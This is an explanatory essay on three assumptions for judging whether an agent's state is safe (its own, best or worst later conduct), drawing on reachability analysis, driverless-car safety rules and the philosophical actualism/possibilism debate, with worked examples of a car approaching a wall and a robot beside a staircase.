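# Judging a situation safe by an AI's own future conduct or by the worst possible conduct

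## Three assumptions about an agent's later conduct

In control engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a program that runs commands on a computer. A situation is safe for an agent if no failure will follow from it, or if failure is unlikely enough. Whether failure follows depends partly on what the agent does next, so anyone judging safety has to assume something about the agent's later conduct. They may assume that the agent will act as one would expect from its program or its record, that it will act in the most harmful way open to it, or that it will act in the safest way. These assumptions can lead to opposite judgements about the same car at the same spot on the road, and different branches of engineering and computer science have settled on different ones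 while using much the same words.

### States, policies and failure

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. An *action* is anything the agent can do in a state, such as braking. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. "Brake whenever the wall is closer than 60 metres" is a policy. The rule a trained neural network follows in choosing actions is also a policy, even if nobody can write it down.

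The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as failure, such as those in which the car has hit the wall. Staying outside this set for now is not enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes states in which the system has not failed yet but no choice of control can prevent failure, as when a car is one metre from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* why this matters when training an agent on recorded data. If an operator halts a robot each time it comes close to an obstacle, the recordings contain no collisions, but they do contain final moments in which the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a few steps later. A training method that counts every recorded state as safe will therefore put the boundary between safe and unsafe states in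 the wrong place.

The *horizon* is the stretch of time the judgement covers. It may be a finite number of seconds or steps, or it may have no end.

A *disturbance* is anything other than the agent's choices that affects the outcome, such as wind, a wet road or another driver. Modellers treat disturbances in two ways. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions under chance, each action in each state leads to possible next states with known probabilities, which account for the disturbance. In a game model, the environment is an opponent, and modellers consider every move it could make, however improbable.

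Either way, someone has to decide what the disturbance can do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time. They observe that a car with other cars on all sides has no such action, because any of them may swerve into it. If other drivers may do anything, a car in traffic fails the test whatever one assumes about its own conduct.

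### One probability, three judgements

Write $\pi$ for a policy and $p(s,\pi)$ for the probability that an agent which starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ ever reaches the unsafe set within the horizon. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines this quantity for Markov decision processes, together with its largest and smallest values as $\pi$ ranges over all the policies the agent could run. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the highest probability of failure that the assessor will accept, these give three definitions of a safe state:

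- *Own-conduct judgement*: $p(s,\pi_{\text{own}}) \le \varepsilon$, where $\pi_{\text{own}}$ is the agent's actual policy.
- *Worst-conduct judgement*: $\max_{\pi} p(s,\pi) \le \varepsilon$.
- *Best-conduct judgement*: $\min_{\pi} p(s,\pi) \le \varepsilon$.

The tolerance is a separate decision, and it can be zero. For driving, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a one-in-a-billion probability of a fatal accident per hour, a thousandth of the figure they give for human drivers.

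The agent's actual policy is one of the policies over which the maximum and the minimum range, and so

$$\min_{\pi} p(s,\pi) \;\le\; p(s,\pi_{\text{own}}) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} p(s,\pi).$$

If the maximum lies within the tolerance, the other two values do as well. Every state that is safe by worst conduct is therefore safe by own conduct, and every state that is safe by own conduct is safe by best conduct. Neither statement holds in reverse. A state that is safe by worst conduct is safe with any agent, and one that is unsafe by best conduct is unsafe with any agent, so predicting what this particular agent will do matters only for the states in between.

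The inequality requires all three values to use the same horizon and the same account of the disturbance, and the agent's own policy to belong to the range of policies being compared. These conditions are easy to break by accident, and the last can fail even when the range is narrowed for a good reason. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk, on a slippery road with a parked truck in the line of sight, to find out whether the car's policy looked as though it aimed at the collision. For each moment before the impact, they computed the minimum, actual and maximum probability of hitting the pedestrian. They left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a comparison with such timid driving would be unfair. If the car being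 judged did stop in that situation, its probability of hitting the pedestrian could fall below their minimum, and the inequality would not hold.

The choice of assumption also matters more in some situations than in others. In the original accident, the gap between the maximum and the minimum averaged only 0.18. The car's choices therefore had little influence on whether it hit the pedestrian, even though its own policy scored a high average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 at the minimum to 1 at the maximum. The researchers then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and how much could be seen past the truck. Over 21 versions of the scene, the average gap rose to about 0.50. An assessor could have assumed almost any conduct in the original accident and got a similar answer, but doing so in many of the variants would have been a serious mistake.

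Xue and colleagues call the states that are safe under a given policy its "feasible set", and the states from which at least one policy stays safe the "largest feasible set". They describe calculating the largest feasible set as *policy-independent*, meaning it depends only on the environment and the available actions. The worst-conduct judgement is also policy-independent, but the own-conduct judgement is *policy-relative*, so a software update can change the verdict even when the car and the road stay the same.

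The worst-conduct question is a standard problem in model checking, the automated verification of systems against a specification. *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (2023) formulates it as deciding whether the probability of reaching bad states stays at or below a threshold for all possible "schedulers", the field's word for policies.

Mathematicians who study differential equations make a similar distinction. In *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach*, a set is viable if at least one solution from each starting point stays inside it, and invariant if all of them do. When only one solution exists, the two properties coincide, just as best, own and worst conduct coincide for an agent with no choices left. In control engineering, a "controlled invariant set" is a set of states that the agent can always remain in by choosing suitable actions,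 so despite its name it corresponds to best conduct.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall. It can brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 5 m/s², to a top speed of 30 m/s. The horizon is five seconds, and the unsafe set contains every state in which the car has reached the wall. Everything is deterministic, so each policy hits the wall with probability 0 or 1.

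Under the best conduct, the car brakes at once. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, $20^2/(2\times 6)$, or 33.3 m. Under its own policy, the car brakes after one second, perhaps because its software waits for a second sensor to confirm the wall. It covers 20 m in that second and 33.3 m while braking, for a total of 53.3 m. Under the worst conduct, the car accelerates. It covers 50 m in the two seconds it takes to reach top speed and another 90 m in the remaining three seconds, for a total of 140 m.

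| Distance to the wall | Best conduct (needs 33.3 m) | Own conduct (needs 53.3 m) | Worst conduct (covers 140 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 60 m | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 150 m | safe | safe | safe |

At 40 m the crash is avoidable, but the car will still hit the wall at about 12.6 m/s. The best-conduct verdict is true, but it is useful only to someone who can change what the car does within a third of a second. After that, the car will have coasted to within 33.3 m of the wall, and even the best conduct could not prevent a crash.

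At 60 m, the own-conduct verdict is only as reliable as the assessor's knowledge of the policy. The verdict holds if the car starts braking within 1.33 seconds. If the software sometimes takes 1.5 seconds, the car will hit the wall on those occasions.

The agreement at 150 m depends heavily on the five-second horizon. Under worst conduct, the car ends the five seconds 10 m from the wall at 30 m/s. It needs 75 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall a third of a second later. With no time limit, no distance is safe by worst conduct, whereas the other two verdicts hold for as long as the car stays parked. A short horizon can also make the car's own policy look safer than it is. If the car starts 40 m from the wall, it covers 37 m in two seconds, so it would count as safe over a two-second horizon even though it is then 3 m from the wall and still moving at 14 m/s.

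Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, studied almost the same problem with learned policies. They simulated a vehicle heading towards a fixed obstacle under maximum braking to find the largest feasible set, which contains the feasible set of every policy. They then trained policies by five methods and released each from the same 15 starting states. Two methods produced policies that stopped in time from all 15, while the other three produced policies that failed from at least one state where braking would have stopped the vehicle in time. Ordinary training can therefore leave a gap between a policy's own conduct and the best possible conduct.

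### Worst disturbance and worst conduct

Control engineers usually use "the worst case" in a different sense from those above. In reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that works out which states can lead to failure, the phrase describes the disturbance, such as wind, while the controller is assumed to act as well as possible. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) defines the region to avoid as the states from which the disturbance can force the system into failure within the horizon "despite the controller's best effort". *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same combination, in which failure is inevitable under some worst-case disturbance whatever the controller does.

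*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines a state as safe if *for every* strategy of the disturbance *there exists* a control signal that avoids failure. Assuming the worst conduct would instead require *every* control signal to avoid failure. The definition is still strict about the disturbance, which can react to everything the controller has done up to the present instant but cannot foresee what the controller will do later. Paudel and Borquez note that this advantage makes the resulting judgement conservative. The safety games in *Towards Responsible AI* similarly count a state as safe when the agent has a strategy that wins against a hostile environment.

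"Safe in the worst case" is ambiguous unless the report says whether it means the worst road conditions or the worst conduct by the car. Suppose rain can cut the car's braking from 6 to 3 m/s². The car then needs 66.7 m to stop under the best conduct and 86.7 m under its own policy, which has a one-second delay. At 70 m, an engineer can correctly report that the car is safe in the worst case, meaning that the best conduct would stop it even in the rain. A listener might take this to mean that the car is safe whatever it does, but under its own policy it would hit the wall in that rain. At 60 m, the car is safe by its own conduct on a dry road but unsafe by the best conduct in the rain. This does not contradict the ordering of the three judgements, which holds only while the disturbance stays the same.

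A choice between an agent's own conduct and the worst possible conduct therefore leaves out the assumption that control engineers use most. They have good reason to use it, because the analysis that identifies the safe states also yields the control policy that keeps the system safe, and an engineer building the controller can install that policy. The reason is much weaker when somebody else trained the agent's policy and the assessor can neither replace it nor override it in time.

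Assumptions about conduct can also change partway through a single judgement. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driverless cars that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced, contains an example which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out with a proof. A car travels at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$. During a response time $\rho$ the rear car may do anything, and the worst it can do is accelerate at its maximum rate $a$. After that it must brake at a rate $b$, while the car in front may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$ from the start. No collision occurs if the gap is greater than zero and also greater than

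$$v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

A wall is equivalent to a vehicle in front with $v_f = 0$, so the last term vanishes. With the example car's figures and a response time of one second, the rule requires 74.6 m, which is between the 53.3 m required under the car's own conduct and the 140 m required under the worst conduct. The assessor no longer has to predict what the car does in its first second, but must be certain that it brakes afterwards. Hasuo quotes milder sample values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s². These give a required distance of 59.1 m at 20 m/s. A car 60 m from the wall therefore passes with Hasuo's values but fails with the example car's, mostly because Hasuo's response time is shorter.

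## Whether one's own later choices may be taken as given

An assessor who predicts that a car will brake treats the braking as a fact about the world, like the wetness of the road. People can predict their own conduct in the same way, but they also decide it. Since the 1970s, moral philosophers have debated whether someone who knows they will choose badly next week may treat that choice as a fact when deciding what to do today, even though they will be free to choose well. This is called the actualism/possibilism debate. It is about what a person ought to do, so it bears on safety only by analogy.

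### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from a 1978 essay by the philosopher Holly Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman. Timmerman and Cohen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), give it as follows. Professor Procrastinate receives a request to review a graduate student's paper, which the student will soon present as a job talk. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are:

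1. She agrees and reviews the paper, and the student gets a first-rate job offer.
2. She declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else, and a second-rate offer follows.
3. She agrees but never reviews the paper, and the student gets no offer.

Nothing prevents her from writing the review. But if she agreed, she would freely choose not to write it.

Actualists hold that she ought to decline. They compare what would actually happen if she agreed (no offer) and if she declined (a second-rate offer). Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Both camps can accept that she is able to write the review but would not. They disagree about whether "agree and review" should count as an option when she decides.

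One argument for possibilism is that if she ought to agree and write the review, it seems to follow that she ought to agree. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended a version of actualism in 1986, deny that this follows. In their view, she ought to agree and write the review when the choice is between whole courses of action, but she ought to decline when the choice is only between agreeing and declining. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, doubts that people use "ought" in this way. If one adviser told her to decline and another told her to agree and write the review, they would seem to be contradicting each other, not answering different questions.

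### Excuses and foreseeable disasters

The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own vices. The professor escapes a duty that a more diligent colleague would have, only because she is lazy. In a harsher case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, although he is free to kill nobody. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one.

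The main objection to possibilism is that it can require an act that leads to the worst outcome. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman imagine that Alice is invited to her ex-partner's wedding. She could attend and stay sober, but if she went, she would get drunk, drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilists still have to say she ought to accept, however many people would die.

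They usually reply that Alice has an unconditional obligation to accept and stay sober, and a conditional obligation to decline if she would not stay sober. This reply softens the verdict, but in making it they concede that the prediction matters to what she should do next.

A possibilist can let an outsider take the professor's conduct as given, while denying that she may do so herself. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that a friend who knows she will never write the review should tell her to decline. Like the professor, the friend has to do the best he can, and since nothing he says will get the review written, the best he can do is keep her from agreeing to it.

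Baker thinks each side can refute the other because ordinary morality contains three principles that conflict. The first is that a foreseeable lapse is a decisive reason to avoid the situation that would bring it on. The second is that an act is right if there is decisive reason to do it. The third is that a wrong act does not become right because the person would otherwise freely do something worse. Suppose a tennis player who has just lost would punch his opponent if he went over to shake hands. The first two principles imply that he is right to walk away, but the third implies that his rudeness is still wrong. Baker prefers to resolve the conflict by treating self-control as an imperfect skill. The player can try to stay calm but cannot guarantee that he will, so approaching the net is a risk he has good reason to avoid.

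*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on using such predictions, but holds that the standards of a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some force for everyone else. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism*, go further and propose two separate "oughts", a view they call hybridism. On this view, the professor morally ought to agree but practically ought to decline. The moral "ought" covers what she is answerable for, while following the practical one limits the damage. Hybridism gives up on a single answer, but has the advantage of separating blame from planning.

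### What a present intention can secure

Taking one's own present conduct as given can go badly wrong. In another of Smith's examples, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally, without accelerating. It would be best for her to stay in her lane at her present speed. If she does change lanes, accelerating would disrupt the traffic less. So, given that she will change lanes, she ought to accelerate. But given that she will not accelerate, she ought to stay in her lane. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate while staying in her lane and hit the truck.

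Smith concluded that people should not treat as fixed what they are freely doing at that moment. So the fact that the professor is about to agree has no bearing on whether she ought to agree. In *Actualism Has Control Issues*, Cohen and Timmerman ask actualists why her later failure to write the review should have any bearing, if she has the same kind of control over it.

Securitists count a later act as open to an agent, or "securable", only if she could form some intention now that would lead her to perform it. If the professor would put off the review whatever she resolved today, the review is not securable, and she ought to decline. Now suppose that she would write the review if she sincerely decided today to do so, but that she will not make that decision and would agree only as a false promise. The review is then securable, and she ought to agree. An actualist who asks only what would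 happen if she agreed would tell her to decline in both cases.

Securitism still excuses people whose vices cannot be overcome by a present resolution. It also allows a person's obligations to change when she has done nothing wrong and learned nothing new. Cohen and Timmerman show this with another version of the wedding, in which attending sober is worth +20, attending and drinking −20, going home to do research +15, and going home to play video games +5. No decision Alice makes in the afternoon would keep her sober at the wedding or get her to do research at home. The best course she can secure then is to go home and play games, so securitism implies that, as of the afternoon, she ought to play games that evening. Once she is home, she can secure the research by deciding to do it, so she then ought to do research.

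### Probabilism

All these views assume that there is a fact about what the agent would freely do. Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, deny this. They argue that if it were already true that Jones will do something tomorrow, the matter would be settled, and Jones would not be free to settle it. Freedom therefore requires an open future, in which a person's future free acts have only probabilities, strictly between 0 and 1. On their view, the agent ought to take the immediate act with the highest expected value.

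Their example is Stella, a doctor who can give a patient two injections. Both together cure him, while the first alone harms or kills him. Let $b$, $m$ and $w$ be the values of giving both injections, neither, and only the first, and let $p$ be the probability that she gives the second after giving the first. Starting the treatment is better than not starting it when $pb + (1-p)w > m$, which means

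$$p > \frac{m-w}{b-w}.$$

The paper gives three sets of values and sets $p$ at 10%. The last column below applies the formula to them.

| Case | Both ($b$) | Neither ($m$) | First only ($w$) | Expected value of starting at $p = 10\%$ | Start if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-treatment harms him | +10 | 0 | −10 | −8 | 50% |
| Half-treatment kills him | +10 | 0 | −10,000 | −8,999 | 99.9% |
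| Half-treatment kills him, but so will the illness | +10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | −8,999 | 0.01% |

Stella is equally unreliable in all three cases, but she should start the treatment only in the last, where the patient has almost nothing to lose. Actualists who think she would not give the second injection would say she should never start, while possibilists would say she should start in every case. Probabilism gives more sensible answers, and it works just as well for someone who believes that the future is fixed but does not know what will happen.

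It is a weaker answer to the complaint about excuses. In the middle row, Stella is free to give both injections but has no duty to, because she is only 10% likely to follow through. A doctor who was 99.95% likely to follow through would have that duty.

### Predicting an act while choosing it

Actualism and probabilism both require the agent to form a view of her own later acts. Decision theorists have a related dispute about whether people can assign probabilities to acts they are still deliberating about. Liu and Price ask whether someone can believe there is a 70% chance she will do something while she is still choosing whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi gave the best-known arguments against such probabilities, and Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

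One of the arguments concerns betting odds, which decision theorists often use to measure how probable someone thinks an event is. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and somebody offers her £10 if she picks tea. She can guarantee a win by picking tea. Whether she takes the bet depends on the prize and on how much she wants coffee, so her decision is no evidence of how likely she thought she was to pick tea.

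Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, claims that the probabilities an agent assigns to the options it is choosing among play no useful role in deliberation, a view he believes Spohn shares. He does not hold that such probabilities are contradictory in themselves, so the thesis is milder than its critics sometimes suggest. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the arguments from betting, agency and decision theory, and suggests several theoretical uses for these probabilities. The disagreement may be partly verbal. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, the thesis holds if a degree of belief is just a disposition to bet, but fails under a trivial extension of that model.

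Even if Levi is right, the professor can probably still predict her failure. Today she is deciding whether to agree, and she will decide later whether to write the review. Levi's thesis would rule out the prediction only if she were deciding on the whole course of action at once, which is how possibilists describe her choice. She also only has to expect certain acts, not defer to her later *beliefs* as van Fraassen's reflection principle would have her do.

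Prediction and decision seem to be different ways of forming a view of one's future. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose thoughts neuroscientists control through a brain implant. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She now expects to go for a walk, but she has not decided to. A decision would also have given her a view of her future, but one based on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

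*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's choice cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and the situation and no randomness in how the agent decides. If the claim is true, it affects outside assessors too, and an own-conduct judgement can be impossible even when the AI's policy is completely deterministic.

### Planning around a later self

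The professor can fail without changing her mind about what is best. Other people foresee that they will want something different later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists of rational choice face a parallel question about such people, which is whether a person should settle for a worse course now because of what will seem most attractive later.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s how such conflicts can arise from impatience alone. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Today, £110 in 31 days is worth more to them than £100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, £100 at once is worth 100 to them and £110 the next day is worth only 55, so they take the £100. Strotz found that people who discount for delay avoid this problem only if their discount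 rate is constant.

Peter Hammond's 1976 example is a person tempted to try an addictive drug. The best outcome is to enjoy the drug for a while and stop, the next best is never to start, and the worst is addiction. This matches the professor's ranking, but after starting, the person will *prefer* to continue. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best today, starts taking the drug and becomes addicted. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last decision, asking what they will want then. They rule out every plan that depends on choosing differently and pick the best of what remains, which is never to start.

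Edward McClennen defended a further possibility, *resolute* choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later sticks to it because they adopted it, even though they would choose differently if they considered the later decision on its own.

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore his pleas. Suppose that hearing the song and sailing on is worth +10 to him, sailing past with his own ears blocked is worth 0, shipwreck is worth −10, and the discomfort of the ropes is worth −3. If he is naive, he listens untied and ends up with −10. If he is sophisticated, he gets 0 with wax or 7 with ropes. If he is resolute, he listens untied and gets 10, provided his resolve holds.

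McClennen's case for resolute choice rests partly on this advantage, since a resolute person does not need ropes. But with these numbers, Ulysses does better untied only if his resolve is more than 85% likely to hold. Critics also ask why a later self who prefers the rocks should care what an earlier self planned. Reliance on later selves also fails in the procrastination paradox, where an agent keeps leaving a task to them and never does it.

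### What could justify assuming the worst

Suppose failure means that the student gets no offer. Once the professor has agreed, the student is safe by best conduct, because the professor could write the review, and unsafe by own conduct, because the professor would not. The car 40 m from the wall is likewise safe by best conduct and unsafe by own conduct. Actualists and sophisticated choosers reason from own conduct, while possibilists reason from best conduct. Securitists also look for the best, but only among the courses that a present intention would bring about. Probabilists use the probabilistic form of own conduct, but set the acceptable risk according to the stakes, whereas a safety assessor would fix a tolerance. Naive and resolute choosers both count on best conduct, but differ in whether they then carry it out.

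Only some of the ethical arguments apply to judgements of safety. The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people's future failings. Saying that the student is at risk excuses nobody, so that objection is no reason to avoid own-conduct judgements. The main objection to possibilism does apply, because the student gets no help from a review that the professor could write but will not.

None of these views involves assuming the worst of oneself, and the usual examples cannot show whether people should. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* lists the features that define such cases: doing the act badly is the worst option, and the person would in fact do it badly. The person's actual conduct is therefore also the worst possible conduct. Suppose instead that a punctual professor would write the review within a week. Actualists and possibilists would both tell her to agree.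 Only someone who assumed the worst would tell her to decline, and the student would needlessly lose a first-rate offer.

The best argument for assuming the worst is that the stakes can be lopsided. When half the treatment kills a patient who would otherwise live, Stella should refuse unless she is more than 99.9% likely to finish. Few people could honestly claim to be that reliable, so in practice she should act as though she would fail, even if she thinks it unlikely. The argument depends on having a harmless alternative. When the illness will kill the patient anyway, Stella would still refuse if she assumed the worst, because refusing scores −9,999 and stopping halfway scores −10,000. She would give up a likely cure to avoid a loss of one.

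A person might also have no evidence about their later self, or expect that self to be hostile. Jacob Ross gives the example of a woman whom Satanists are about to kidnap and corrupt. Even then, someone who assumes the worst must limit which acts they consider. A professor who declines could still write to the student's prospective employers and disparage the student. If she assumes the worst whether she declines or agrees, the student is unsafe either way, so the assumption doesn't help her choose.

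Ulysses deals with this by limiting what he can do. Once he is tied up and his crew cannot hear him, he cannot steer the ship onto the rocks, whatever he chooses. The ship is then safe from him even under his worst possible conduct, so nobody on board has to predict how he will respond to the song, though they do have to trust the knots and the crew.

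## Computing which states are safe without predicting the agent

Control engineers can calculate which states are safe without predicting what the agent will do, just as the crew could test Ulysses' knots without knowing how he would respond to the song. One method, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, finds the states that are safe by best conduct. It needs a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, a list of the actions open to the agent, and bounds on the disturbance. If the disturbance exceeds those bounds, the results no longer hold. With one change, the same calculation finds the states that are safe by worst conduct.

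### Working backwards from failure

Let $l(s)$ be the margin to failure in state $s$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. Let $V(s)$ be the smallest margin that will ever occur from $s$ onwards if the agent does its best and the disturbance is as bad as it can be. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give a recursion for this value over a finite number of steps. Without a time limit it becomes

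$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{d}\, V(s') \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ and disturbance $d$. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest of those still to come, whichever is lower. Because the minimum over $d$ stands inside the maximum over $a$, the disturbance can depend on the action. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that this does not mean the wind reacts to the pilot. Among all the possible winds, one will happen to be the worst for whatever the pilot does.

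The equation can be solved by setting $V = l$ everywhere, recomputing every state's value from those of the states that can follow it, and repeating until nothing changes. Values never rise from one pass to the next. After $k$ passes, each state's value is the smallest margin within $k$ steps, so stopping early gives the verdict for a shorter horizon.

The states whose final values are positive form the largest controlled invariant set, which *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines as the union of all safe invariant sets. The proof is short when there are finitely many states. If another pass leaves a positive value unchanged, some action must lead, under every disturbance, to states with values at least as high, so the agent can remain among positive values forever. The states with positive final values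 also include every controlled invariant set outside the unsafe set. If $c$ is the smallest margin in such a set, all its states start with values of at least $c$. From each of them the agent has an action that keeps it in the set, so no pass can push a value there below $c$, and the final values stay positive.

The equation usually has other solutions too. For example, if no margin is below zero, $V = 0$ everywhere is a solution, but it would mark every state unsafe. Starting from the margins and iterating downward leads to the highest solution, the *greatest fixed point*, the one that marks the largest controlled invariant set.

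For worst conduct, replace the maximum over actions by a minimum:

$$V_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \min_{a}\,\min_{d}\, V_{\text{worst}}(s') \Big\}.$$

A state now keeps a positive value only if no combination of actions and disturbances leads from it to failure. (Using the action that the agent's own policy would take, in place of either the maximum or the minimum, gives the own-conduct version.)

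### Six cells beside a staircase

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 is the top of a staircase and counts as failure, and cell 5 is against a wall. The margin is the cell number. At each step, the robot can move one cell away from the stairs, stay where it is or move one cell towards them. It may then slide towards the stairs, by up to two cells if it began the step in cell 1 or 2, where the floor slopes, and by up to one cell if it began in cell 3, 4 or 5.

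| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Best conduct, pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Best conduct, pass 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Best conduct, pass 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst conduct, pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst conduct, pass 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst conduct, pass 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the best conduct, a robot in cell 2 moves back to cell 3 but may then slide two cells, to cell 1, so the first pass lowers the value of cell 2 to 1. The same pass lowers the value of cell 1 to 0, because a robot there can slide down the stairs even if it moves back. The second pass therefore lowers the value of cell 2 to 0. A robot in cell 3 can move back to cell 4 and then slide at most one cell, which returns it to cell 3. The third pass changes nothing, so cells 3, 4 and 5 are the largest controlled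 invariant set.

Under the worst conduct, the robot moves forward and slides at every step. It goes from cell 5 to cell 3, then to cell 1, then to the stairs. Cell 5 is safe for two steps, and no cell is safe for three.

### Why the worst-conduct set is often empty

Giving an agent another action can only raise the maximum in the best-conduct recursion and lower the minimum in the worst-conduct one, if it changes them at all. So as an agent becomes more capable, its best-conduct set can only grow and its worst-conduct set can only shrink. Lengthening the horizon can shrink both. If an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, a single state from which failure is possible makes every state unsafe by worst conduct. A program with permission to delete a company's database is an extreme case because it can cause a failure in one step.

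A shorter horizon makes some states count as safe again, but perhaps only until the horizon ends. Cell 5 is safe for two steps, yet those steps can leave the robot in cell 1, from which even the best conduct may not save it. If somebody intends to take over at the end of the horizon, the worst-conduct passes should start from the final best-conduct values instead of the margins. Cell 5 is then still safe after one pass, and no cell is safe after two. The robot can therefore do anything for one step from cell 5, provided that a competent controller takes over right after. The driving rule that Hasuo proved also assumes the worst conduct first and the best conduct afterwards.

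A horizon is a physical limit when the agent's resources run out at the end of it. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for two steps, and then its wheels lock so that it can't even slide. If it starts in cell 5, it will never fall down the stairs, whatever it does.

Removing actions can work without any time limit. Suppose an interlock allows the robot only to move back when it is in cell 3, and only to move back or stay when it is in cell 4. Every remaining action keeps it in cells 3 to 5, so its worst-conduct set now equals its best-conduct set. Shields remove actions in this way. A rail between cells 2 and 3 that the robot can neither cross nor slide under would have the same effect, without anyone having to calculate which actions to forbid. The software equivalent is taking away a program's permission to delete a database.

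### Names for the two sets

Mathematicians and engineers developed these ideas separately and named them differently. Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012), in *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets*, call the best-conduct set the "viability kernel" and the worst-conduct set the "invariance kernel". *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) reserves "viability kernel" for systems without disturbances and uses "discriminating kernel" for systems with them. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use "viability kernel" even for systems with a hostile disturbance.

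Engineers more often describe the dangerous states. A *backward reachable tube* contains the states that lead to a target set at some time within the horizon. In safety analysis, the target is the unsafe set. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that a tube is "minimal" if the control makes it as small as possible and "maximal" if the control makes it as large as possible. The minimal set of dangerous states therefore corresponds to the maximal set of safe states, and *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) obtains the maximal invariant set by computing the minimal reachable set.

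| Assumption | Name for the safe states | Name for the remaining states |
|---|---|---|
| Best conduct | Viability kernel, discriminating kernel, largest feasible set, maximal controlled invariant set | Minimal backward reachable tube |
| Worst conduct | Invariance kernel | Maximal backward reachable tube |

"Maximal" means something different when the target is a goal. The control then steers towards the target while the disturbance opposes it, whereas a worst-conduct safety judgement needs both to push towards failure. The software that Bansal and colleagues describe has one setting for whether the control minimises or maximises the value and another for the disturbance, so one wrong word can change the assumption about conduct.

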